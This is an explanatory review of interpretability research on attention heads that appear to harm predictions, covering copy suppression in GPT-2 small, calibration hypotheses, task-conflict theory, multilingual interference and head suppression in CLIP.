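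They computed the score on a made-up task in which the model sorts words into plants, sports and animals, and selected the five GPT-J heads with the highest scores. Direct logit attribution confirmed that these heads promote the labels they attend to. On prompts with swapped labels, they raised the false label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the true label's. For 100 random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41.

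Zeroing these five heads, about 1% of the total, closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and swapped labels over the 14 datasets. Accuracy with correct labels fell only slightly, so the gap closed mainly because the model did better on prompts with swapped labels. Zeroing five random heads barely helped and sometimes widened the gap. If those random heads came from all layers, some of the contrast could reflect a general difference between late and early heads. Even so, this is the most complete evidence for any group of heads in this section, as it includes attention, direct attribution, ablation and a control. The researchers also selected the heads on one task and tested them on others, so the result does not come from picking heads that suited the test questions.

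More than half of the gap remained. The researchers suggest that they may have missed some of the responsible components, or that zeroing itself did damage. Setting a head's output to zero when it is normally far from zero leaves the residual stream in an unusual state, which could hide part of the benefit.

These heads are harmful only because the labels are false. In a further test on film reviews, the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". Answers read from the earlier layers were then no better than chance, because the model could not have learned in training which letter stood for which class. It can learn this only from the examples, and a head that finds examples of the same class and promotes their label is a good way to do so.

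Head 19 in Llama-2, which Zhou and colleagues used as their example of an unbiased head, behaves this way. It attends more to the example whose class matches the new review, and its attention alone gave the right label 35 times out of 40 because the examples were correctly labelled. If the labels were swapped, the same attention would favour the wrong label nearly every time. An experimenter who knows that the examples are unreliable has a reason to remove such a head, but its attention pattern doesn't show that it is harmful.

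## The view that these heads restrain overconfident predictions

The heads described so far push the model towards a wrong answer. A few others lower the score of an answer that the rest of the model already favours, even on tests where that answer is nearly always right. One explanation is that these heads reduce overconfidence. A few confident mistakes can dominate the log loss, so reducing confidence can lower the average loss even though it also lowers the probability of right answers.

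### Two heads that write against the right name

The best-known examples come from GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John, where the right next word is "Mary". Wang and colleagues called the three main heads that raise its logit "name movers" and the two that lower it, L10H7 and L11H10, "negative name movers". L10H7 means head 7 of layer 10, counting from zero.

The negative name movers' weights determine the sign of their effect. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, multiplied it by a head's fixed matrix $W_O^hW_V$ and converted the result into logits, which simulates a head that attends only to that name. For each of the name movers, the name had one of the five highest logits in more than 95% of cases. For the negative name movers, this happened in 98% of cases after the researchers reversed the sign of the matrix, compared with 12% for an average head.

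Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads help the model to hedge, which would limit the loss when the model is wrong. They didn't test the idea, but a simple calculation shows that hedging can reduce the loss. If a model answers 100 two-option questions, gets 95 right, and always favours its chosen answer by a logit margin of 5, its average log loss is 0.26, nearly all of it from the five mistakes. A head that shrinks every margin from 5 to 3 leaves accuracy at 95% and cuts the loss to 0.20. The average margin of the correct answer falls from 4.5 to 2.7, so an experimenter who looked only at the margin would call the head harmful.

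However, hedging brings no benefit on the sentences about Mary and John. The model's average margin there corresponds to a probability of about 97% for the right name in a choice between the two, but the model ranks that name higher more than 99% of the time. It is therefore slightly underconfident in this choice, and the two negative heads contribute to that. If their restraint is useful, it must be on other text. Small changes to the sentences can make the model less reliable. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned the right name a second time, such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time.

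### How copy suppression works

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, set out to describe what L10H7 does on ordinary text. They used OpenWebText, an open replica of the web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. They concluded that the head's main role is to lower the score of words that the model is about to repeat, which they called copy suppression. It has three steps, which they illustrate with the phrase "All's fair in love and":

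1. Earlier layers predict that the next word is "love", because "love" has already appeared and words in a text often recur.
2. At the word "and", L10H7 detects this prediction in the residual stream and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head adds a vector to the stream that lowers the logit of "love".

The probability of the right word, "war", rises even though the head adds nothing to its logit. If "love" has a probability of 40% before the head acts and "war" has 30%, lowering the logit of "love" by 1 reduces its probability to about 20% and raises that of "war" to about 40%, because the probabilities must sum to one.

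McDougall and colleagues found many such cases in real text. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the earlier layers predicted "Adobe", and the head lowered that prediction in favour of "passwords". To estimate how common this is, they looked at the 5% of predictions for which the head mattered most, which accounted for half of the head's total reduction in loss. They counted a case as copy suppression if a word from the text was among the ten leading predictions at the head's input, among the two words the head attended to most, and among the ten words it lowered most. In a sample of these predictions, 80% met all three conditions.

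### Evidence from the weights

A sample of real text can't show what the head would do with other words, so McDougall and colleagues also examined its weights directly. Let $u_a$ be the unembedding vector of token $a$, and let $e_b$ be the vector that represents token $b$ after the first MLP. The researchers computed two tables with an entry for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, which has about 50,000:

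$$L_{ab}=u_a\cdot W_O^hW_V\,e_b \qquad\qquad T_{ab}=(W_Q\,u_a)\cdot(W_K\,e_b)$$

$L_{ab}$ is the change in the logit of $a$ when the head attends only to $b$. $T_{ab}$ measures how well $b$ matches what the head looks for when the model is predicting $a$. If the head suppresses copies, attending to $b$ should lower $b$'s own logit more than any other, so $L_{bb}$ should be among the most negative entries for $b$. Predicting $a$ should also draw attention to earlier occurrences of $a$, so $T_{aa}$ should be the largest entry for $a$.

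Both predictions held for most of the vocabulary. For 84.70% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten that the head lowered most, compared with about 0.02% expected in a random table. For 95.72% of tokens, the predicted token was the best match for the head's attention.

The second result has another possible explanation. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to represent input tokens and to compute output logits, so the head might attend to earlier copies of the current word. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing the prediction $u_a$ in the query with $e_a$, the vector of a token that the model has just read. The match became much weaker, which suggests that the head responds mainly to the model's prediction.

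Many of the exceptions in the first table are function words such as "of", "the" and "in". The first result also holds fairly well on real text. Where the head gave an earlier word more than 10% of its attention, that word was among the ten most lowered tokens in 78% of cases. The attention result is less certain, because a real query contains more than one predicted token. When the researchers reduced real queries to the unembedding vector of the token the head attended to, the head's attention to that token often fell considerably. Some other part of the residual stream therefore helps direct the head's attention, and the researchers could not identify what it represents.

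### How much of the head's effect copy suppression explains

To measure how much of L10H7's effect comes from copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else the head does and checked how far the model's predictions changed. At each position, they kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. They then kept only the part of each remaining output that lowers the logit of the token it came from. In "All's fair in love and", the reduced head can lower the logit of "love" and do almost nothing else.

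They compared the reduced head with a full mean ablation of the head's direct effect. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ:

$$\text{share explained}=1-\frac{\bar D_{\text{reduced head}}}{\bar D_{\text{mean ablation}}}$$

Copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect. Restricting only which tokens the head could draw on gave 95.2%, and restricting only what it could write gave 81.1%. Copy suppression explained more where the head mattered most, reaching 88.1% in the top 1% of cases.

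The share of the head's effect that the mechanism explains depends on the measure and on how strictly one defines the mechanism. The reduced head recovered 82% of the net effect on log loss, but only 45% when the researchers averaged the sizes of the changes, so that gains on some tokens could not cancel losses on others. In a stricter test, they recomputed the head's attention from the strength of each predicted token alone, and the share explained fell to 25%. It rose to 61% after they included related words and fitted a scale and an offset for each token.

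L10H7 suppresses closely related words as well as exact copies. In 42% of the cases with strong attention, the attended token was among the ten most lowered tokens but was not the most lowered. In nine-tenths of those cases, the most lowered token was a close relative, such as "prison" for "prisons". The reduced head leaves out these related words, which is one reason it may miss some genuine suppression. But the same ablation preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, so preserving a high share of a head's effect does not by itself prove that the head suppresses copies. The evidence for L10H7 is convincing mainly because the tests on text, the weights and the ablation agree.

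### What removal does on ordinary text

L10H7 improves the model's predictions on OpenWebText. The model's average log loss is about 3.03, and removing the head's direct effect raises it by 0.0102. Removing its indirect effect through later layers adds another 0.0016. Removing the direct effect alone lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 1%, which is small overall but large for a single head, out of 144, that mostly lowers scores.

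The head's effect on individual tokens varies widely around the average. McDougall and colleagues found that it raises the loss on almost as many tokens as it lowers it on. Most heads in the last three layers, not only negative heads, have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of tokens. L8H10 and L9H5 do harm on the majority, although both lower the loss on average. Almost any late head could therefore look harmful on a test set of a few hundred unrepresentative tokens.

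If L10H7 restrains confidence, removing it should also make the model's predictions more concentrated. McDougall and colleagues tested this by computing the entropy of the final prediction with and without each head's direct contribution. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. Most heads lower the entropy, as expected of components that help narrow down the next word. L10H7 raises it more noticeably than any other head, and L11H10 and L8H10 also raise it noticeably.

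Higher entropy improves calibration only if the model was too confident. To check whether it was, the researchers plotted how often the model was right against the probability it assigned to its predictions. From this curve they computed an overconfidence score, which is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model and 1 for a model that is always certain. According to their chart of each head's contribution, L10H7 reduces overconfidence, while most heads increase it.

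They also state that removing L10H7's direct effect is enough to turn the model from net overconfident to net underconfident. This is hard to reconcile with the chart, because removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more overconfident. The two terms may have been swapped by mistake, since a change from underconfident to overconfident would fit both the chart and the entropy result. Until someone repeats the measurement, the entropy result is stronger evidence than the calibration result that the head restrains the model.

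### Why the same head looks harmful on a narrow task

Copy suppression explains the behaviour on the sentences about Mary and John without any mechanism specific to names. The name movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared in the text. L10H7 therefore attends to the earlier "Mary" and lowers its logit, as it would lower the logit of the incorrect word "love" after "All's fair in love and". However, the name that the name movers copy is nearly always correct.

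McDougall and colleagues confirmed that the name movers trigger the suppression. They replaced the signal that the negative heads receive from the name movers with the corresponding signal from sentences about unrelated names. L10H7 normally attends far more to "Mary" than to "John", but after the replacement the difference in attention weight was only 0.08. For L11H10, the difference was almost zero.

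McDougall and colleagues note that the suppression is too weak to change the model's first choice. Removing the two heads can therefore raise the average margin on these sentences while hardly affecting accuracy, which is already close to 100%. An experimenter would find the heads clearly harmful when measuring the margin but see almost no effect on accuracy. Neither experiment would show that L10H7 lowers the loss on ordinary text.

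The link to the name movers also complicates ablation. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the average margin fell by only 5% because later heads changed their output and compensated for the loss, an effect called self-repair. The negative heads contributed to this simply because they had less to suppress, and L10H7's effect on the margin even became slightly positive. McDougall and colleagues measured self-repair by adding up the change in every later component's contribution to the margin, and attributed 39% of it to L10H7 and L11H10. Much of the rest comes from heads that start to copy the name themselves.

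Researchers had already noticed heads of this kind in another narrow test, in which they gave models a sequence of random tokens and then repeated it. Induction heads promoted the token that had come next the first time, but some other heads attended to the same place and made that token less likely. The researchers called this anti-copying. McDougall and colleagues, who call it anti-induction, suspected that these heads were suppressing copies that the induction heads had already predicted.

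To test this, they scored heads in several families of models on both tasks by how strongly each head directly pushed against the right answer. Among heads that did so on both tasks, the two scores were strongly correlated, and L10H7 ranked first on both. Suppressing names and suppressing repeated random tokens thus seem to result from one general behaviour. Someone who had studied only one of the tasks might have concluded that the head had a special rule for names or for random sequences.

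### Why such heads form

McDougall and colleagues explain what L10H7 does but not why training produced it. They offer three hypotheses, which they describe as speculative.

One hypothesis is that negative heads reduce overconfidence. When a model already gives a token a probability close to 1, raising its logit further barely lowers the loss if the token is correct, but increases the loss much more if it is wrong. The entropy and calibration measurements fit this hypothesis, but they would look much the same if better calibration were a by-product of something else.

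The second explanation is that negative heads correct naive copying. Most words are more likely to appear in a text once they have already appeared, so a simple and useful rule for an early layer is to predict them again. Later heads could form to cancel this rule where it goes wrong. McDougall and colleagues point out that, on this account, "copy suppression" describes the heads better than "calibration".

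The third explanation applies to models like GPT-2 small that use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to compute output logits. In such a model, a token's vector, if passed unchanged to the output, produces a high logit for that token. Negative heads might form to stop the model from predicting that every token will be repeated. This cannot be the whole explanation, because negative heads also occur in models with separate matrices. But it might explain why the strongest ones that McDougall and colleagues found were in GPT-2 small and a set of similar models trained at Stanford, which all share the matrix.

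All three hypotheses predict that L10H7 will fail to suppress function words, so this exception doesn't settle which is right. One occurrence of "the" is little evidence that it will appear again soon, so there is no copying to correct. Function words also tend to have short unembedding vectors in GPT-2 small, which could lead to less confident predictions and to weaker repetition through the shared matrix.

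It is hard to tell whether L10H7 corrects copying or restrains overconfidence, because an unjustified copy is also an overconfident prediction. But L10H7 acts by attending to earlier tokens, so it can suppress only those tokens or closely related ones. It can't restrain a confident prediction of a new, unrelated word. If the model were overconfident in general, training could correct this by shrinking the final scale, which would weaken all predictions. The head's narrow scope is therefore easier to explain as a correction of copying.

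McDougall and colleagues suggested testing the second hypothesis by examining checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, to see whether suppression appears together with copying. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) ran such a test on the same name task in *Copying Before Suppression*, using Pythia, a family of open models released with 154 checkpoints each. Early in training, these models come to prefer the wrong name, the one that appears twice. After 2,000 of 143,000 steps, the 160-million-parameter model chose the right name in only 32% of cases, with an average margin of −0.75. Its loss on general text was falling steadily at the time, and its preference for the wrong name soon reversed.

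Dahiya and Blondin found a set of heads in the early model that copied the repeated name. They chose the heads on one set of prompts and then, on other prompts, replaced each head's output with its average over sentences in which no name was repeated. This raised the margin by 0.80. When they changed the name at its first mention, in these heads' input only, the heads' effect shifted towards the new name. This is good evidence that the heads were copying a name rather than favouring one answer for some other reason.

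They then took the head that suppresses the repeated name in the finished model and traced it back through training. The table gives the head's figures in the 160-million-parameter version. The last column is its direct contribution to the logit of the repeated name.

| Point in training | Attention to the repeated name | Push on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.85 | −1.34 |
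| End of training | 0.93 | −6.22 |

Copying therefore came first, and suppression followed as the model recovered. Giving the early model the finished weights of this one head raised its average margin from −0.75 to +0.85, which is 35% of the improvement over all of training. The share was 68% in the version with 410 million parameters and 41% in the version with 1 billion.

The naive-copying hypothesis predicts this order of events. The calibration hypothesis fits less well, at least on these prompts. When the early model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one, the probabilities averaged only 2.4% and 1.2%, far below the range where further confidence brings diminishing returns.

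But the Pythia head improves the model's performance on the task by lowering the wrong name's score, whereas L10H7 lowers the right name's score. Dahiya and Blondin selected the Pythia head because it was helpful, so their study doesn't trace how a head like L10H7 develops. They also don't establish why copying develops first. Suppression may be useful only once there is copying to suppress, or the order may depend on the training data.

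A much smaller model provides some evidence on the other side. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a transformer trained to sort lists, in which one head copies a token and another attends to the same token and suppresses it. The two heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head can't read the copying head's output. That makes it hard to argue that the suppressing head corrects an earlier head's error, and the paper concludes that it helps calibrate the copying head instead. A toy model that sorts numbers is weak evidence about why a head forms in a language model, but it shows that suppression can arise without an earlier copy to react to.

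### How far the finding extends beyond GPT-2 small

The detailed analysis of weights and ablations covers one head in a small model from 2019. McDougall and colleagues repeated the attention test on GPT-2 medium, and the two heads that best matched the pattern were among the three that pushed hardest against the right name. They also found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Copy suppression therefore can't be merely a response to dropout, which OpenAI used when training GPT-2.

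In the published version of their paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) reported copy suppression in Pythia models of up to about 6 billion parameters and in Llama-2 7B and 13B. On ordinary text, the strongest copy-suppression head in each Llama-2 model suppressed the copied token much less than L10H7 does in GPT-2 small. They suggest that models with more heads spread the behaviour across them. On the name task, the effects in Llama-2 were smaller still, and the heads no longer fell into one group that promotes the right name and another that opposes it, so larger models seem to solve the task differently.

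These tests on Llama-2 measured how heads change the logits of copied tokens. They didn't establish how the heads work or whether removing them makes the model overconfident. There is evidence of copy suppression in several model families, but the evidence that it restrains confidence comes almost entirely from GPT-2 small.

L10H7 also raises the wider question of how often a head's behaviour on a narrow test differs from its behaviour on ordinary text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined this in Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model made by Anthropic. The tool of the same name shows where a head attends across a large sample of text and which features produce that attention. Features are directions in the model's internal vectors that correspond to recognisable concepts. The paper concluded that a head's behaviour on broad text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

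One of the heads that Luger and colleagues studied was already known for picking the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most strongly in ordinary text was a multiple-choice question. The head seemed to have a broader role of finding material in the text that the model was about to mention again and copying it. In a dialogue, for instance, it helped identify the next speaker. Luger and colleagues think this is a single behaviour, but they checked only a handful of examples and had no description precise enough to test on the rest.

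A second head attends to the item that doesn't belong. In 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, the head attended from the country's name to the one foreign city more than to any other city 98% of the time. The researchers call this same-set suppression, but the head suppresses its own attention to matching items, not the logit of a predicted word, so it is not an example of copy suppression. This behaviour is only part of what the head does. It was clear in sentences written to test it but much harder to recognise in ordinary text.

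The clearest mismatch involved a head that earlier research had linked to counting the characters in a line, which a model must do to know where to break the line. On ordinary text, the same head also connects the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words such as "interpretability". Its activations for the three behaviours form separate clusters, so the head appears to perform unrelated functions. Luger and colleagues didn't remove any of these heads or measure the effect on loss, so their case studies don't show whether the heads help or harm the output. An experimenter who removed the line-counting head and tested only line breaks would miss any effect on years and long words.

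## The view that training on conflicting tasks produces heads that harm one task

If two tasks in the training data require different uses of the same information, the head that carries it can end up as a compromise between them. The setting with the lowest average loss may suit neither task exactly, and the model may do better on one of them without that head. Nguyen and colleagues proved in a small mathematical model that ordinary training can produce such a head. They also raised the accuracy of three chat models by removing at most three heads.

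### A compromise between two tasks

The model takes lists of three numbers as input. The variables $U$, $V$ and $W$ are each randomly +1 or −1, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive constants.

| Task | Input | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | $(U, V, 0)$ | $bV$ |
| B | $(U, 0, W)$ | $aU + cW$ |

The model multiplies the three inputs by coefficients $w_0$, $w_1$ and $w_2$ and adds the results. $U$ is irrelevant in task A, so the ideal $w_0$ there is zero, but in task B it is $a$. The model has to use the same coefficient for both. Its average squared errors are

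$$R_A = w_0^2 + (w_1-b)^2 \qquad\qquad R_B = (w_0-a)^2 + (w_2-c)^2$$

The tasks don't conflict over $V$ and $W$, so joint training sets $w_1$ to $b$ and $w_2$ to $c$. The average of $w_0^2$ and $(w_0-a)^2$ is lowest at $a/2$, halfway between the two ideals.

Suppose $a$ is 2 and $b$ and $c$ are both 3. The trained model then has coefficients of 1, 3 and 3. If $U$, $V$ and $W$ all equal 1, it outputs 4 in both tasks, but the correct outputs are 3 in task A and 5 in task B. Suppose one head supplies the whole coefficient on $U$ and nothing else. The table shows the squared errors when an experimenter weakens or removes that head.

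| | Head intact ($w_0=1$) | Weakened by a tenth ($w_0=0.9$) | Removed ($w_0=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 1 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Task B | 1 | 1.21 | 4 |
| Average | 1 | 1.01 | 2 |

Removing the head eliminates the error on task A but doubles the average error. Even weakening it slightly raises the average, so gradient descent keeps the head despite the harm to task A. Training has succeeded, because no other coefficients would give a lower average error.

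Conflict between tasks is not enough to make removing the head helpful. If the ideal coefficient were 2 for task A and 4 for task B, training would settle on 3, and removing the head would raise task A's squared error from 1 to 4. Removal sets the coefficient to zero, so it helps only a task whose ideal coefficient is closer to zero than to the compromise. In practice, such a task should ignore the information or use it in the opposite direction.

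The result also depends on how the coefficients are divided among the heads. Because the average error depends only on the sum of the three heads' contributions, training could reach the same predictions with each head supplying a third of every coefficient. In that case, no head would be harmful on either task. Removing any one head would leave coefficients of 2/3, 2 and 2, and task A's error would rise from 1 to 1.44.

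### How gradient descent places a feature in one head

Nguyen and colleagues proved that gradient descent tends not to divide the coefficients in this way. For each input number $j$, head $h$ has four trainable numbers, $q$, $k$, $v$ and $o$, which take the place of its query, key, value and output matrices. The head compares the input with two fixed vectors that point in opposite directions. Softmax over the two scores gives two attention weights, and the difference between them is a hyperbolic tangent. The head's contribution to the coefficient is therefore

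$$c_{hj} = o_{hj}\,v_{hj}\tanh(q_{hj}k_{hj}) \qquad\qquad w_j = \sum_{h=1}^{3} c_{hj}$$

All four numbers start close to zero, where $\tanh(qk)$ is nearly equal to $qk$. The contribution is then roughly the product of the four numbers, and each number changes at a rate proportional to the product of the other three. If all four equal 0.02 in one head and 0.01 in another, those in the first head grow eight times as fast, so the gap widens quickly. Growth slows as the total nears its target, because the gradient is proportional to the remaining error. The other heads have hardly changed by the time the leading head supplies almost the whole coefficient.

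Their first theorem shows that if the starting values and the step size are small enough, training converges to the best average predictions, and each coefficient ends up almost entirely in one head. When the starting values have a typical size of $\alpha$, each of the other heads contributes at most a constant times $\alpha^4$. Each of the three heads is equally likely to end up with the coefficient, independently for each input number.

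Their second theorem gives the effect of removing the winner for $U$. This head holds neither $V$ nor $W$ with probability 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. In that case, removing it lowers task A's error by about $a^2/4$ and raises task B's by about $3a^2/4$, which gives the changes of 1 and 3 in the example. The error formulas imply that task A's error falls more often than this. Task A doesn't use $W$, so its error falls whenever different heads hold $U$ and $V$, even if the head that holds $U$ also holds $W$. Different heads hold $U$ and $V$ with probability 2/3.

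These proofs rest on strong simplifications:

- The weight matrices are diagonal, so a head never mixes one input number with another.
- The features are fixed in advance. Training decides only which head carries each one, whereas a language model must also learn the features themselves.
- Training starts very close to zero and uses plain gradient descent on noiseless data, with the exact average error at every step.
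- The model has a single attention layer and no MLPs.

Nguyen and colleagues also say that they used GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to help construct and prove the theorems, and that they checked the results.

The diagonal matrices matter most for the conflict because they prevent the model from combining input numbers. The third input number is always 0 in task A and never 0 in task B, so it identifies the task. A model that could combine input numbers could learn to ignore $U$ in task A, and would not have to compromise between the tasks. A language model can often distinguish tasks from the prompt, such as adding two numbers and answering a question about a passage. This kind of conflict should therefore persist only where the model fails to separate the tasks or lacks the capacity to treat them differently.

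### Removing heads from language models

The experiments on chat models came before the theory and motivated it. The three models were SmolLM3 (with its step-by-step reasoning mode off), Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. The first two have 576 heads and Llama has 672. For each model and task, the search had three steps:

1. They zeroed each head by itself, scored the model on a set of discovery questions, and kept the ten heads whose removal helped most.
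2. They tested all 165 pairs and triples of those ten heads on the same questions and chose the best set, which could also be a single head. When two sets tied, they preferred the one that spoiled fewer answers that had been right.
3. They fixed the choice and compared the model with and without those heads on separate test questions.

For Llama, this takes 837 trial ablations, whereas testing every triple of heads would take about 50 million. The table gives percentage accuracies before and after removal. The numbers in brackets are the net gains in correct answers, calculated from the accuracies.

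| Task (test questions) | SmolLM3 | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (1,000) | 70.4 → 83.5 (+131) | 89.5 → 90.9 (+14) | 68.0 → 74.3 (+63) |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions (3,270) | 82.6 → 84.9 (+77) | 80.2 → 82.4 (+70) | 78.7 → 81.3 (+83) |
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation (10,042) | 75.8 → 77.1 (+130) | 75.0 → 76.7 (+164) | 71.6 → 73.8 (+215) |
| MBPP, short Python programs (500) | 50.4 → 52.0 (+8) | 60.4 → 62.2 (+9) | 47.8 → 53.0 (+26) |

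The 13.1-point gain on arithmetic is far too large to be due to chance in the selection of test questions. The MBPP gains are much less certain. SmolLM3's net gain of eight programs could mean, for example, that it solved 28 new problems and failed 20 it had solved before, and chance could easily produce such a split. The search can't have inflated these results, because it didn't use the test questions to choose the heads. But Nguyen and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen heads, and they note that a search on different discovery questions might select other sets of heads or give different gains.

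The mathematical model predicts that a head that harms one task helps another. In the experiments, each set of heads was scored only on the task for which the search had selected it, so the results do not test this prediction. Nguyen and colleagues say that their theory offers one possible mechanism and does not identify what caused the gains in the chat models. On BoolQ, for instance, a head that always pushes the answer towards "yes", or always towards "no", could explain a two-point gain without any conflict between tasks.

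A competing explanation comes from the code-completion experiments in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*. The researchers trained a classifier to predict from a model's attention patterns whether its next token would be right, and ranked heads by their influence on that prediction. When a model with 15 billion parameters had to predict where a line of code ends, zeroing a few highly ranked heads produced a net gain of up to 271 right answers out of 2,000 (13.6 percentage points). The researchers had chosen the examples so that the intact model got exactly half of them wrong, which left more errors to correct than an ordinary sample might.

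They suggest that a model may contain several circuits, or groups of components, that can perform the same task, and that removing a few heads ends a competition between them. This explanation needs only one task, but they acknowledge that it is an untested guess. Accuracy rose whether they removed heads whose patterns pointed to wrong answers or to right ones, so the gains don't come simply from removing heads associated with mistakes.

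### Interference between languages

Multilingual models allow a better test of the conflict explanation, because a researcher can pose the same problem in several languages and compare a head's effect in each. Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, ran this comparison on XLM-R, a multilingual text-analysis model with 144 heads. Earlier research had found that a model of fixed size gets worse at all its languages once it has to learn too many, an effect called interference. Researchers usually attribute interference to a shortage of capacity and add parameters to fix it. Held and Yang proposed that some heads specialise in patterns of one language and add noise when the model reads another, in which case removing those heads should improve the model's performance in the other language.

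They fine-tuned the model on English examples only and tested it in 15 languages on XNLI, where it has to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They scored each head by its Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a shared reward among players:

$$\varphi_h = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{A\in P}\big[V(A\cup\{h\}) - V(A)\big]$$

$V(A)$ is the model's accuracy when only the heads in $A$ are active, minus its accuracy with no heads. The average is over the sets of heads already active when $h$ joins, with the heads joining in random order. A negative value means that adding the head lowers accuracy on average. The sign is an advantage over the gradient-based score that Michel and colleagues used to rank heads, which measures how strongly a head affects the loss but not in which direction.

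Suppose a model has two heads and is right 40% of the time with neither, 60% with only the first, 50% with only the second, and 55% with both. Adding the second head first raises accuracy by 10 points, and adding it last lowers accuracy by 5, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 2.5. The value is positive even though removing that head from the complete model would raise accuracy by 5 points. Held and Yang reduced this problem by measuring each head's effect only while at least half of the heads were active. An exact calculation would require testing $2^{144}$ sets of heads, so they estimated the values from random samples, using 512 questions per language. They removed every head whose value was negative even at the top of its margin of error and left all other weights unchanged.

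On XNLI, removing between four and nine heads per language raised accuracy in all 15 languages, by 1.6 points on average. The gain ranged from 0.4 points in Swahili to 3.8 in Chinese and was statistically significant in 12 languages. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads lowered accuracy by an average of 3.5 points, according to a calculation from the reported results, so the gain on this task depends on which heads one removes.

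The results were more mixed when the model had to label parts of speech. In seven of 13 languages, no head had a reliably negative value, so there was nothing to remove. Five of the other six improved by 1.3 to 2.2 points. In the sixth, Chinese, removing 18 heads raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%. Removing 18 random heads also raised it, to 55.3%, so about two-fifths of the largest gain in the study had little to do with which heads were removed.

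The best evidence of a conflict is the fifth head of layer six. On XNLI, its value was positive for Swahili and strongly negative for the other 14 languages, although the sentences were translations of one another. In a Swahili example, the head connected the endings of two verb forms that both mean "I live". Held and Yang suggest that the head detects an infrequent pattern in Swahili and mostly adds noise in the other languages. Swahili also had the least training data of the 15 languages, so the difference could come from scarce data as well as from grammar.

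A further test makes the conflict look weaker. Held and Yang took the four heads that were harmful in English and removed them for every language, and accuracy in Swahili fell only from 63.4% to 63.3%. Those four heads probably include the one that favours Swahili, because it was among the two most harmful in each of the other languages. The loss in Swahili is far smaller than the gains elsewhere, whereas in the mathematical model of Nguyen and colleagues, the task that needs the head loses three times as much as the other task gains.

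Moreover, removing the four English heads raised accuracy across the 15 languages by 1.6 points on average, as much as choosing heads separately for each language. Because these heads do similar harm in 14 languages, they don't seem to specialize in one. They may instead have helped predict missing words in the model's original training, and fine-tuning on XNLI may have failed to weaken them. The conflict would then be between tasks rather than languages. The study can't distinguish these possibilities because it examines only the finished model.

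### Heads in an image model

CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 that learns to match images with captions, shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. One part of the model turns an image into a vector, another does the same for a caption, and training brings the vectors of matching pairs close together. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* that some heads in the image part pick up misleading cues or noise from the uncurated web data used to train such models.

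Their method weakens a head without zeroing its output. CLIP divides an image into patches, each with its own token, and adds a class token whose final vector represents the whole image. To suppress a head, Lin and colleagues multiplied its attention to all patches by 0.1 and rescaled the weights to sum to one again. A head that originally gives 20% of its attention to the class token and 80% to the patches would then give about 71% to the class token and 29% to the patches. The vector it adds to the residual stream therefore contains much less information from the patches.

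They first suppressed each of the 144 heads in a small Chinese version of CLIP separately. They measured mean recall, which is the average of how often the right image for a caption appears in the top one, five and ten results. The intact model scored 79.9%. Suppressing the most harmful head raised this to 81.1%, while suppressing the most useful one lowered it by up to 3.7 points. They then suppressed every head whose individual suppression had helped, which raised mean recall on separate test images from 81.1% to 82.6%.

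Two search methods were used to look for better combinations of heads to suppress, each with about 1,000 image-caption pairs. A genetic algorithm started with many random selections of heads and repeatedly combined and altered the best ones, favouring those that made each caption more similar to its own image than to the most similar wrong image. The other method gave each head an adjustable strength and trained only those strengths by gradient descent. The genetic algorithm typically suppressed between 28% and 40% of all heads, far more than the handful suppressed in the experiments on language models.

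Both methods improved the models on most tests. The largest gain, 11.1 points, came from the largest Chinese model, whose mean recall in finding captions for images rose from 42.9% to 54.0%. That test used the whole dataset, including the pairs used for the search, but the same model also gained 9.0 points on a different dataset. The English models gained less, usually one to three points. Lin and colleagues infer that the benefit depends on the quality of the original model. The Chinese models had trained on about 200 million image-caption pairs, compared with about two billion for the English ones. Some of the harmful heads may therefore result from insufficient training rather than from a compromise between tasks, which would remain even after perfect training.

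The search used ordinary photographs, but Lin and colleagues also measured the effect on other kinds of images. The figures below are the percentages of captions for which a small English model ranked the right image first.

| Images | Intact | Genetic algorithm | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images (average of 9 sets) | 74.8 | 77.4 | 77.5 |
| Pictures of code | 27.7 | 20.3 | 22.3 |
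| Pictures of calculations | 21.0 | 21.3 | 18.3 |
| Pictures of Chinese text to translate | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The gain on natural images and the loss on pictures of code fit the view that some heads help with one kind of image and harm another. Lin and colleagues attribute the loss partly to the difference between these pictures and the photographs used in the search, which also fits this view. They also point out that such tasks require reasoning that CLIP did not learn, and the intact model's low scores support this.

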